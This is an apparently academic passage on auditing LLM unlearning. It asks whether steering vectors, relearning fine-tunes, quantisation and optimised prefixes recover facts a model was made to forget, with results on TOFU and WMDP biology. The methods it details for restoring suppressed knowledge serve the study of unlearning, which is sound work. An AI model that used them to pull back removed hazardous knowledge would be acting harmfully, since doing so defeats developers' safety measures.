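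This experiment supports the rival explanation of the bird results. If a researcher moves a hidden state from a model that knows the answer into an unlearned model, and the unlearned model then answers correctly, this shows only that it can still read out answers. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, avoid this problem by moving hidden states from the unlearned model into one that still knows the answer. They compare the result with what happens when the hidden states come from a reference model.

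### One vector for every question

A donor doesn't have to be given the test question. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on TOFU's fictional authors, then trained the models to say they didn't know when asked about two of those authors. In English, Qwen's score on the forgotten questions fell from 93 to about 3.

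To build the steering vector, the researchers went back to the original model and made it forget a different set of authors. They asked the original and this new version the same English questions about those authors, then averaged how unlearning had changed the hidden states, which gave one vector per layer. They subtracted these vectors from the hidden states of the first unlearned model while it answered questions about the two authors it had forgotten.

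Steering recovered about half of the lost score in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma. Vectors made from English questions also recovered answers in the other four languages, most successfully in Chinese. Vectors that Xiang and colleagues made from Chinese questions recovered between 38% (Russian) and 68% (English) in Qwen. Random vectors of the same size had a much smaller effect.

These vectors seem unlikely to contain the forgotten facts, even though they come partly from a donor model that knows them. The researchers never asked the donor about the two authors while building the vectors. They also used the same vector for every question at a given layer, and one fixed direction cannot contain dozens of different answers. The effect in other languages is further evidence, since a vector that contained English words would help little with an answer in Turkish. This experiment satisfies premise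 2 far better than the experiment with birds.

The vectors probably carry the habit of refusing. The model had learned to say that it didn't know, and subtracting that habit let it answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the method also worked on versions of Gemma unlearned by gradient ascent, which does not teach a refusal. It recovered between 42% and 81% there, depending on the language. Either way, the vector removes an obstacle, and the birthplace or book title has to come from the model's own weights.

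The percentages are upper limits. To estimate the worst possible leak, Xiang and colleagues deliberately tuned the steering strength on the same forgotten questions they used to measure it, and picked the layers that gave the best score, which requires knowing the answers. They also didn't steer a reference model for comparison. A model that had never learned about the two authors, but had learned to refuse questions about them, would also start answering once the refusal was removed, and some of its guesses would be right. Guesses probably don't account for 90% of the score on fictitious authors, but nobody has measured how much they contribute.

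### Steering and light compared

The mouse experiments and the steering experiments differ in what the experimenter records, when, and what goes back into the brain or model.

| Experiment | What the experimenter records | When | What goes in | In a subject that never stored the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on engram cells | Which cells are active | During the lesson | Light on those cells | No freezing |
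| Seyitoğlu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues | The forgetful model's response to the question | At the test | More of the same response | No such test |
| Jang and colleagues | The original model's features for the test picture | At the test | Ten times the missing part | Up to 99.6% correct |
| Kim and colleagues | The knowing model's hidden state for the test question | At the test | The whole hidden state | 100% correct |
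| Xiang and colleagues | The effect of forgetting other authors | Before the test | One vector per layer for every question | No such test |

In the mouse experiments, the label does not change after training, whereas the donor experiments with birds and with TOFU take a new signal from a healthy system for every test item. The equivalent in mice would be to record a healthy mouse's brain activity in the shock cage and play the recording into an amnesic mouse. If the amnesic mouse froze, few people would conclude that it remembered the cage.

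Self-derived steering vectors have no equivalent of the label that marks memory cells in optogenetic experiments. In effect, they amplify whatever the cue already evokes, so they can't help if the cue evokes nothing. Their successes are therefore more convincing evidence that the answer was still stored than successes with a donor's vector. But a failure is less informative than it would be with optogenetic stimulation, because light can reach a memory that the cue no longer activates.

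Xiang and colleagues' vector more closely resembles the drug roflumilast, which restored sleep-deprived mice's recognition of a stranger. Neither is specific to the item being remembered. But the vector had to be derived from an experiment on a closely related model, while roflumilast was already available as a medicine.

The last column shows the most important difference. In mice, the path from the labelled cells to fear has to form during learning, as the control with a silenced CA1 showed. In a language model, the path from a hidden state that represents "Lima" to the word "Lima" serves every fact about Lima, so a model can have it without knowing anything about a particular author. Activating the answer is therefore a poor test of memory in a model, however carefully the researcher chooses the features.

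A better counterpart to the mouse experiment would strengthen the model's representation of the author in the early layers, at the author's name, and leave the later layers to produce the birthplace. The information about Lima would then have to come from the weights. The same stimulation should produce only guesses in a reference model. If it produced "Lima" there too, the representation must already have contained the answer.

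## Recovering facts by changing the weights

Steering leaves a model's weights alone. An auditor can instead train the model a little more and see whether the forgotten facts return. Psychologists have used a similar test since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he had forgotten them, and timed how long he took to learn them again. Psychologists call the time saved *savings*:

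$$\text{savings} = \frac{t_{\text{first}} - t_{\text{again}}}{t_{\text{first}}}.$$

If a learner takes 20 minutes to memorise a list and 12 minutes to relearn it a month later, the savings are 40%. Some trace of the first session has probably survived, even if the learner could not recall any syllables before relearning the list. The learner may also have got better at memorising lists in general. Timing them on a new list of the same length would show whether they had.

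For a language model, this comparison requires a reference model that relearns the same facts. Some unlearning methods deliberately slow later training, which would hide any savings.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to fine-tune a model without teaching it the answers it is tested on. They randomly split the forget set into two parts, $T$ and $V$, made a model unlearn both, then fine-tuned it on $T$ and tested it on $V$. They chose facts that cannot be inferred from one another, so training on $T$ should not teach the model anything about $V$ and should only undo whatever unlearning did to both parts.

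They also defined what complete removal would mean. Let $\theta$ be the weights before unlearning, $U$ the unlearning method, and $Y$ the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the fact if

$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0,$$

that is, if knowing the unlearned weights gives no help in working out the answer. This is close to the definition of storage failure, and it is stricter than a comparison of outputs with a reference model, because it covers everything in the weights.

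Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B. They tried unlearning with RMU, training on wrong answers, and *gradient difference*, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The facts included the years of major twentieth-century events, and each run used 628 questions for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. They measured how much was recovered by the *recovery rate*, the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after fine-tuning divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was above 88% for every method.

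The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge the model recovered, because a model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scores 68%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 60%. Above the guessing level of 25%, that is 35 points out of a possible 43, or 81%. A model can also infer some answers from other facts. For example, it can infer that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975 if it knows when Franco died. Neither problem is large enough to account for the result.

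The results were different for invented facts. Deeb and Roger trained the model on random birth years for people with random names, then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. They also fine-tuned a model that had never seen the birth years, and its best score on the held-out ones was 31.2%. So the fine-tuning taught the model very little about the held-out birth years, and the two low recovery rates are about what we would expect from a model that had kept none of them.

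In a further experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then used gradient difference to unlearn them by changing only the second half. The weights that held the birthdays therefore stayed intact. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the birthdays from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. This shows that the test can recover birthdays that gradient difference has only hidden, at least when it hides them by changing later layers. The test's failure to recover them in the main experiment is therefore some evidence that ordinary gradient difference removed them. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a brief extra round of training are easier to erase.

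These results are sensitive to small mistakes in the data. In an earlier version of the birthday data, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and fine-tuning recovered the forgotten birthdays. After Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. It isn't obvious why a few contradictory entries made such a difference.

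### Names that return without being mentioned

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether fine-tuning would make a model recover a name that did not appear in the fine-tuning text. They first used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten of TOFU's authors, including Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, who wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". When asked to complete a list of his books, the unlearned model followed the first title with "Tensor Law". Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned it on questions that mentioned the first title but not the second, and it produced "Le Petit Sultan".

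They did the same with a Llama 2 model that had unlearned Harry Potter. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily". After fine-tuning on passages from the books that never mentioned Hermione Granger, it gave her name.

In both experiments, the missing names returned more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often after heavier unlearning. More fine-tuning did not always help, and on TOFU the success rate fell after about 40 steps. Hu and colleagues checked that the fine-tuning text alone was not enough to infer the missing names. That check matters more for Hermione, because a model could infer her name from many other things it knows about the books, whereas one invented book title gives no clue to another.

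A simpler experiment shows what the recovery depends on. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 to memorise lists of common first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on the same lists, cut off at "Anthony" so that the fine-tuning text never included "Mark". The table shows how often the model produced the pair in 100 tests afterwards.

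| Fine-tuning steps | Pair appeared once | Pair appeared 3 times | Pair appeared 5 times | Pair appeared 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The model trained on the pair only once serves as a control. If the fine-tuning itself had taught models to follow "Anthony" with "Mark", this one should have produced the pair too. The recovery must therefore come from the strength of the link formed before unlearning.

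### The form of the question

In the name experiment, fine-tuning on lists of women's names brought back the pair 20% of the time, and even gibberish brought it back 9% of the time. So the new text doesn't have to be about the forgotten material, but it's unclear what the two do need to have in common. Work on the BLUR benchmark had concluded that a shared topic matters most. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that BLUR's sets of fine-tuning text differed in size, so some models had been trained for longer. When they gave every model the same number of steps and used the best score each reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, the filler text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

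That comparison has a weakness, because it scored answers by how many words they shared with the original model's answers. An unlearned model that has started writing nonsense can raise this score just by writing normal sentences again.

In their main experiment, Yoon and colleagues made a Llama 2 model forget ten TOFU authors and tested whether it could give their exact names when asked, for example, which author was born in Kuwait City on a given date. They compared fine-tuning on other questions about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, with fine-tuning on questions that asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model had not been made to forget. The questions about different authors restored the forgotten names more often after all three unlearning methods they tried. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, these questions needed only a few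 fine-tuning steps to restore names, while the questions about the same ten authors restored none however long the fine-tuning lasted.

This result is good evidence of access failure. The questions about the same authors did not help, even though they contained the names the model had to produce, along with their birthplaces. The more successful questions contained only other people's names. The model could not have guessed "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from those, so the name must have come from the weights. As with spurious forgetting, many facts became unavailable together and returned together.

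Yoon and colleagues attribute the recovery to shared sentence form. They measured similarity by counting the character changes needed to turn one sentence into another, and the more successful text was about twice as similar to the test questions (0.45 against 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1). But it also had the same kind of answer as the test questions, a person's full name, so the experiment can't show whether the wording or the kind of question matters more. They also found that unlearning resists relearning better if developers first rephrase the forget set in many ways, which suggests that wording has at least some effect.

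### When the whole model has stopped working

Relearning can restore a model even after severe damage. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) put the model Yi-6B through 100 successive rounds of unlearning on scientific abstracts and computer code. Training on random labels cut its accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 0.1%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 80.8%. Neither *quantisation* nor prompting restored models in this state, even when the prompt included five examples from the forget set.

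Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision, usually to save memory, and this can undo unlearning. Suppose unlearning changed a weight from 0.31 to 0.34. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns both values into 0.3, so the change disappears. Rounding follows the same rule for every weight and adds no information about any fact, so a fact that returns after quantisation must already have been in the model. But quantisation recovers facts only when unlearning has changed the weights very little. A change from 0.31 to 0.36, for example, would become a larger change, from 0.3 to 0.4. After 100 rounds of unlearning, many weights have probably moved too far.

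The return to 80.8% is weak evidence that the forget set was still in the weights, because Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the forget set itself. The final score was higher than the original, so the fine-tuning must have taught the model something. Accuracy on the retain set is better evidence. It had fallen from 65.5% to 0.4%, and it returned to 65.3% although the fine-tuning data contained none of that text. The unlearning had blocked abilities that the model still had, and we can learn little from a model in that state about whether it has lost a particular fact.

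Relearning can also fail for reasons unrelated to the forgotten facts. When Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent with a higher learning rate, accuracy on the forget set fell to zero and rose to only 2.1% after fine-tuning on that same set. The model could no longer learn even the text it was being trained on. An auditor should at least confirm that the model can still learn new facts before taking a failed relearning test as a sign of storage failure.

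### Unlearning that resists relearning

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, developed JensUn, an unlearning method that is much harder to reverse. It trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions from the forget set and to keep its original responses to the retain set. They tested it with 100 questions on five historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. They asked about 30 versions of each question and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model got every version wrong. Before unlearning, Llama 3.2 3B answered at least one version correctly for 76% of the facts.

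The table shows the share of facts that models could still state after 400 steps of unlearning, and after fine-tuning on either unrelated facts or the retain set.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After unrelated facts | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| Refusal training with KL divergence | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

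The length of the unlearning mattered. After only 200 steps of JensUn, fine-tuning on the retain set brought back 23% of the facts.

Singh and colleagues then ran a test closer to Deeb and Roger's. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on the forgotten questions about two of the five subjects and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. In another test, they made a model forget 20 facts about Salem. Fine-tuning it on ten of them recovered one of the other ten, and quantisation recovered nothing.

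If the model originally knew about 76% of the 60 facts, it knew about 46, and relearning brought back at most 9. Some of those 9 may be lucky guesses, since the model had about 30 attempts at each question. There was no reference model to show how many questions a model could answer without having stored the facts. But if even one of the 9 was a real recovery, JensUn had not removed all the facts.

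Whether the other 37 or so facts were gone is harder to say. JensUn's training objective gives little reason to expect removal, since it rewards the model for saying "No idea" and for otherwise staying as it was. It also starts gently. If the model gives the next word of the refusal a probability $q$, the training signal on the model's output scores has a total size of

$$q(1-q)\,\ln\frac{1+q}{q},$$

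compared with $2(1-q)$ for KL divergence, the more common measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. When $q$ is 0.001, these come to about 0.007 and 2. Singh and colleagues present this as an advantage, because smaller changes do less damage to the model's other abilities. But smaller changes also seem less likely to erase facts.

JensUn may instead hide the facts in a way that training on a few of them does not undo. Deeb and Roger warn that if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on some facts may not recover the others. The model had also trained on five rephrasings of every question, and Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that varied wording makes unlearning harder to reverse.

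Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain how unlearning can resist relearning without necessarily removing anything. They split the changes that unlearning makes to hidden states into separate directions. In their simplified theory, the share of the change along direction $k$ that relearning reverses after $t$ steps is about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 t},$$

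where $\sigma_k^2$ is how much the hidden states for the forget set normally vary in that direction, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose that 100 steps reverse 95% of the change in a direction with a variance of 1. In a direction with a variance of 0.01, the same 100 steps reverse only 3%, and it would take 10,000 steps to reach 95%. Most unlearning methods mainly change the high-variance directions, so their effects disappear quickly.

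Xiao and colleagues designed a method that concentrates on the low-variance directions and ran Deeb and Roger's test on historical dates. The original model scored 68.4%. With ordinary RMU, fine-tuning raised the score from 33.0% to 64.3%. With RMU and an earlier technique called CIR, the score rose only from 30.7% to 37.4%. With the new method added to both, it rose from 31.7% to 33.7%. Much of the improvement over ordinary RMU therefore came from CIR.

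On this theory, a model can be slow to recover a fact that it still stores. Shifting every hidden state by the same amount in the same direction loses no information, however many steps the shift takes to reverse. Information is lost only if hidden states that used to differ become the same, and neither the formula nor the test scores show whether that has happened. Xiao and colleagues also argue that the training signal averages out in low-variance directions, so relearning may never reverse the change there. That would still be a limit on relearning, and another intervention might recover the fact.

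A hard-to-reverse access failure therefore explains the JensUn results at least as well as storage failure does. The 9 answers support this explanation, and the failures do not rule it out.

### Whether the tests teach the answers

Relearning may teach a model the facts it appears to recover, which is the same objection Gold and King raised about reminders. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to both fine-tuning and optimised prompts in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*.

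Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each fictitious author. They used Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU existed and so could not have stored anything about these authors. When they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. The same rise in an unlearned model would have looked like recovery to an auditor.

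The model may have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, or how to spot the right option from clues such as an author's nationality. Feng and colleagues say the held-out questions were about different people, but this is true only if they split the questions by author. If they drew 500 of the 2,000 questions at random, about 94% of the authors would have appeared in the training data, and some of the gain could come from ordinary learning about those authors.

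In any of these cases, an auditor has to subtract the rise in accuracy that the same fine-tuning produces in a model that never knew the facts. That rise is a serious problem for multiple-choice tests on TOFU. It is less serious for Deeb and Roger's test on birthdays, where the untrained model reached only 31.2%, and for Yoon and colleagues' experiment, where the model had to write out full names without any options.

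Measured recovery also depends on how an auditor scores the answers. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models that had unlearned the biology part of WMDP, which has just under 1,300 questions. Accuracy returned to about its original level when they scored which answer letter the model preferred, but it did not recover in the same way when they scored which answer text the model gave the highest probability, especially after an unlearning method called NPO. If a model chooses the right letter more often than an untrained model would, that is still evidence of stored information, but it doesn't show that the model can produce the answer unprompted.

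### How much a prompt can carry

The second part of the objection concerns a prefix of 100 tokens that an optimiser chooses to make an unlearned model answer again. In earlier work by Łucki and colleagues, researchers had fitted such a prefix on fewer than ten questions, and the model then scored nearly 55% on the WMDP biology test. Feng and colleagues calculated how much information those answers would need. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits, so the right answers would take about

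$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}.$$

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the prefix can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}.$$

They conclude that the prefix might already contain enough information to produce the answers, in which case the score would not show that the model had kept them.

The answers need even less room than that, because a model gets 25% right by guessing. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options, the least information that can raise accuracy from 25% to 55% is

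$$1300\,\bigl(2 - H(0.55) - 0.45\log_2 3\bigr) \approx 380 \text{ bits},$$

where $H(0.55) \approx 0.99$ bits is the uncertainty about whether a given answer is right. A 100-token prefix has room for this almost four times over.

The prefix has room for the answers, but they still have to come from somewhere. The optimiser used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to at most 18 bits. If those questions reveal nothing about the others, the prefix can contain the remaining answers only if they came from a model.

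The recovered answers could have come from either of two models. If they came from the unlearned model, the test worked as intended. The original model is also a possible source of leakage, like the donor in some steering experiments, because the optimiser also adjusted the unlearned model to bring its hidden states closer to the original's. However, the optimiser compared hidden states only on its small sample of questions, so it was not rewarded for copying the original's answers to more than a thousand others.

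The same reasoning applies to some fine-tuning results. Feng and colleagues cite another experiment by Łucki and colleagues, in which fine-tuning an RMU model on five examples from the retain set raised its score on the same test from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. That is about 420 more right answers, which five examples of other material are very unlikely to have contained. The examples could have taught the model to answer in the expected format again, but it would still have needed the knowledge to choose the right options.

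Feng and colleagues offer evidence that a prefix can carry information. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the biology test until it had memorised the answers, then fitted a prefix on that copy using seven of the questions. Putting this prefix before the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that the prefix had injected knowledge about the test.

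This time the optimiser had a source for the answers, because the copy had memorised them all. But it used only seven questions to fit the prefix, and the ordinary model then answered about 180 more questions correctly. It is hard to see why a prefix fitted to seven questions would encode the answers to so many others. More likely, it helped the ordinary model use facts it already stored, as Baser and colleagues' prefixes may have done for unedited models. One could test this by fitting another prefix on a copy that had memorised scrambled answers. If that prefix raised the ordinary model's score just as much, the gain could not have come from the memorised answers. Feng and colleagues do not report such a control, so their result shows that a prefix can raise the score but not that it supplied the answers.

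## Checking the tests on models whose history is known

When an unlearned model gives a forgotten answer again, an auditor often can't tell whether the model still stored the answer or got it from the test. The auditor can avoid this problem by first trying the test on models whose history is known. A good test should be positive on a model that stores a fact but withholds it, and negative on a reference model, which never learned the fact. A developer can make a reference language model by repeating the training without the fact. In mice, the closest equivalent is an animal whose CA1 was silent during the shocks.

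The reference model also defines what unlearning is meant to achieve. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact if

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ is a reference model, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution over the models that each procedure can produce. They compare distributions because training involves chance, so two reference models are rarely identical. By this standard, the lowest possible score on the forget set isn't the best one. A reference model may get some of the forgotten questions partly right, and a model that refuses them all then differs from it. TOFU and MUSE come with reference models, but WMDP does not, and several papers that use TOFU leave its reference model out.

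### Why reference models are hard to get right

Yong and colleagues trained ten reference networks for their image experiments in about one GPU-hour, but retraining a large language model can be far too expensive. If the model learned the facts in a later round of fine-tuning, a developer needs to repeat only that round, which is how TOFU's reference models were made. But Deeb and Roger suspect that such facts are easier to erase, so a test's error rates on them may not apply to facts learned in the original training.

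A reference model can also learn the missing knowledge from other data, as with Spiderman. Yong and colleagues started their reference networks from weights trained on another image dataset, which may partly explain why a probe could still identify 45% of the aeroplanes.

The reference model may change during the test too. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, studied models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (Lyon, located in, France). They deleted a tenth of the facts and then trained the models on other true facts. Even a model that had never seen the deleted facts regained some of them, because the remaining facts made them likely. Fazel and colleagues therefore count only the excess:

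$$\text{leakage} = \left(M_u^{\text{after}} - M_u^{\text{before}}\right) - \left(M_r^{\text{after}} - M_r^{\text{before}}\right).$$

Here $M$ measures how highly a model ranks the deleted facts (1 means always first), $u$ is the unlearned model and $r$ is the reference model. If the unlearned model rises from 0.10 to 0.20 and the reference model from 0.10 to 0.16, the leakage is 0.04. On one standard graph, a model unlearned with GraphDPO, a recent deletion method, at first ranked the deleted facts nearly as low as the reference model did. Under the training schedule that revealed the most leakage, it leaked 0.044, or 76% of what the deletion should have removed. Because the formula compares rises, a model that starts below the reference model can leak even if both end at the same score.

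Fazel and colleagues contrast this with language models retrained without TOFU-style fictitious authors, which regain none of those facts when fine-tuned on harmless text. But the result depends on the test, since in Feng and colleagues' experiment, a model that had never seen TOFU did improve on multiple-choice questions about the fictitious authors.

### A test tried on invented facts

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, trained nine small language models on invented facts, five times each. In each of the 45 runs, one model learned eight facts, four to be forgotten later and four to be kept, and a reference model went through the same training without the four to be forgotten. They then used five methods to make 820 unlearned models.

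A comparison of each unlearned model with the reference model on the wordings from training failed to detect models that still held the facts. On new paraphrases, these models' loss averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives the right answer, so a gap of 2.82 nats is a 17-fold difference in probability.

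Yang and Yeung therefore built a test from new paraphrases. For each forgotten fact, and for 16 invented facts that no model had ever seen, they calculated

$$\Delta = \text{loss of the unlearned model} - \text{loss of the base model},$$

where the base model is the one from before any of this training. If $\Delta$ is clearly lower for the forgotten facts than for the unseen ones, the test is positive. Because both sets of facts go through the same unlearned model, general damage to that model affects both.

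With only four unseen facts, the test could not have been positive. There are 70 ways to split eight facts into two groups of four, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. With up to 20 unlearned models to check in each run, the most extreme result needed a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. With 16 unseen facts, there are 4,845 ways to split the facts, and the test was positive for 498 of the 820 models.

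The researchers then ran the test on models they had built to hold or lack the facts, using paraphrases they had set aside for this purpose.

| Model | Holds the facts | Positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts, with no unlearning | Yes | 45 of 45 |
| Passes any question about a forgotten subject to the base model | Yes | 35 of 45 |
| Lowers the scores of the forgotten answers by 10 | Yes | 17 of 45 |
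| Reference model | No | 1 of 45 |

The test is very good at detecting facts that haven't been hidden. It often misses facts hidden by the crude method of lowering the answers' scores, because an answer that is too improbable looks more thoroughly forgotten. Also checking that the loss was close to the reference model's caught most of these models. But in 12 of the 45 runs, the score penalty happened to put the loss at about the right level, and a model with all its knowledge intact passed every check. Yang and Yeung expect that relearning would expose such a model, since it should recover at once.

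They also tested the reference model against the fixed limits they had set for successful unlearning, including one on how well a model must remember the facts it was meant to keep. The reference model met all the limits in only one run, and even the model that had unlearned nothing met the limit on kept facts in only four runs. Only 3 of the 820 unlearned models passed, which would have looked like strong evidence against unlearning if nobody had checked the limits.

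Chance variation in training makes the comparison less precise. In each model family, Yang and Yeung trained three reference models on the same data. In a typical family, about nine in ten of the gaps between these models' losses on the same fact were below 0.93 nats. The researchers used each family's variation as the tolerance for a revised standard, which 38 unlearned models met. Of these, 29 came from the Qwen family, where the variation was largest, so the standard is easier to meet when the reference models vary more.

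Yang and Yeung also prove a limit on auditing without a reference model. Suppose all the auditor's measurements are the same in two cases, but the retain set implies the forgotten fact in only one. A reference model would learn the fact only in that case, so the right verdicts can differ, but the auditor has to give the same verdict in both. This problem arose with TOFU, where the reference model had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, compared with about 8 for new questions and answers. The test therefore rejected every unlearned model, however well it had forgotten. Much of the gap in loss may come from the phrasing of TOFU's answers, which a model can learn from the data on other authors without learning anyone's birthplace.

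### Different tests of the same network

Yong and colleagues tested whether networks could relearn aeroplanes from five pictures. They counted how many passes through the training pictures (epochs) each network needed to recognise 90% of new aeroplanes. The table compares these counts with the results of their linear probe.

| Network | Aeroplanes identified by the probe | Runs that relearned | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes by then |
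|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SCRUB | 46% | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| POUR-D | 70% | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SSD | 70% | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| Amnesiac | 75% | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Most reference networks learned to recognise aeroplanes, so relearning alone is weak evidence of storage. For SSD and POUR-D, relearning speed and the probe both suggest that something survived. SCRUB matched the reference on the probe but relearned about ten times faster. That speed is not convincing evidence of storage, because SCRUB scored 0% on the other classes, as would a network that calls every picture an aeroplane. Amnesiac had a high probe score but did not relearn.

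The researchers also measured how similar the networks' hidden states were for pictures of aeroplanes, on a scale from 0 to 1. A held-back reference network scored 0.80 on average against the other ten, and no unlearned network scored above 0.63. They conclude that current methods often produce networks unlike retrained ones, even when the outputs look right. That conclusion is fair, but a low similarity score doesn't show that the aeroplanes are still stored. The lowest score, 0.017, came from a method that damaged its network so badly that it classified only 28% of the other pictures correctly.

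### Output without recovery, and recovery without output

Some of this disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) separated three of these things in a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 numbers, most of them zero, into four, and then reconstructs the 16. The researchers trained it to stop reconstructing one of the 16, called feature B. The network might therefore keep the ability to detect feature B in its input, which is simpler than knowing a fact about the world.

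In one version, the output layer turns negative scores into zero. After suppression, the output could not distinguish inputs with B from inputs without it (AUC 0.505). Restoring a single number, the *bias* that the network adds to every score for B, raised the AUC to 0.815. For example, if the score is −0.2 with B and −0.5 without it, both outputs are zero. Raising the bias by 0.4 changes the scores to 0.2 and −0.1, and the outputs to 0.2 and zero. The bias is the same for every input, so the information about which inputs contain B must have remained in the rest of the network. Reconstruction was still poor, however. The error on inputs containing B fell only from 0.397 to 0.223.

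Samanta and colleagues also took the absolute value of each score. This raised the output, but the AUC was 0.159, far worse than chance. In the example, −0.2 and −0.5 become 0.2 and 0.5, so the score for B is now higher when B is absent. An auditor who checked only inputs containing B would have called the higher output a recovery.

A version with a smoother output function had the reverse problem. Suppression cut the typical output from 0.136 to 0.007, which made the network seem to have forgotten B. But the AUC stayed at 0.85, so the network could still rank inputs as well as before.

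When the researchers let the whole network change during suppression, restoring the bias no longer worked, and a linear probe fell to near chance (0.511). A more flexible probe still reached 0.722, so an auditor with only a linear probe would have missed what remained. Adding a little noise to the hidden states reduced the flexible probe to chance as well, so the remaining signal was faint.

### Five tests of one unlearned language model

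In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar disagreement in a language model. The method they used, which is related to RMU, shifts the hidden states for forget-set text in a chosen direction. The table shows Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing gives 25% and the original model scored 63.9%.

| Test | Random direction | "Truthfulness" direction |
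|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 26.8% | 29.7% |
| Logit lens at the last layer | 26.8% | 28.0% |
| Optimised prefix | 30.1% | 33.1% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set texts | 59.0% | 25.3% |
| Changing the weights to cancel the shift | 62.8% | 62.8% |

The logit lens was unlikely to work here, because at the last layer it gives almost the same result as the model's own output. But Dang and colleagues found that it didn't work at earlier layers either. Fine-tuning the model with the random direction recovered most of the lost score, adding about 410 right answers. The fine-tuning texts probably didn't supply these answers, because cybersecurity texts worked almost as well, raising the biology score to 58.1%.

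The same fine-tuning failed on the model with the truthfulness direction and lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 54.9% to 47.4%, so the fine-tuning did some damage. Cancelling the shift brought both models to within about a point of the original. The researchers needed the original model to find the shift, but an average shift can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. They had no reference model, but it is hard to see where the answers could have come from other than the unlearned models' weights. Dang and colleagues accept that their method may only mask knowledge.

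### How far a result should move the odds

If an auditor knows how often a test is positive on each kind of model, Bayes' rule gives the weight of a result. Let $S$ mean that the fact is stored and $+$ that the test is positive. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid +)}{P(\text{not } S \mid +)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(+ \mid S)}{P(+ \mid \text{not } S)}.$$

If, for example, a test is positive on 90% of models that suppress a fact and 10% of reference models, a positive result moves even odds to 9 to 1 in favour of storage. If another test is positive on 95% of both, a positive result leaves the odds even, although this test "recovers" facts more often. Restoring bird features is almost as uninformative, since it brought even a retrained classifier to 99.6%. Feng and colleagues' concern about injected information is also a concern that $P(+ \mid \text{not } S)$ is high.

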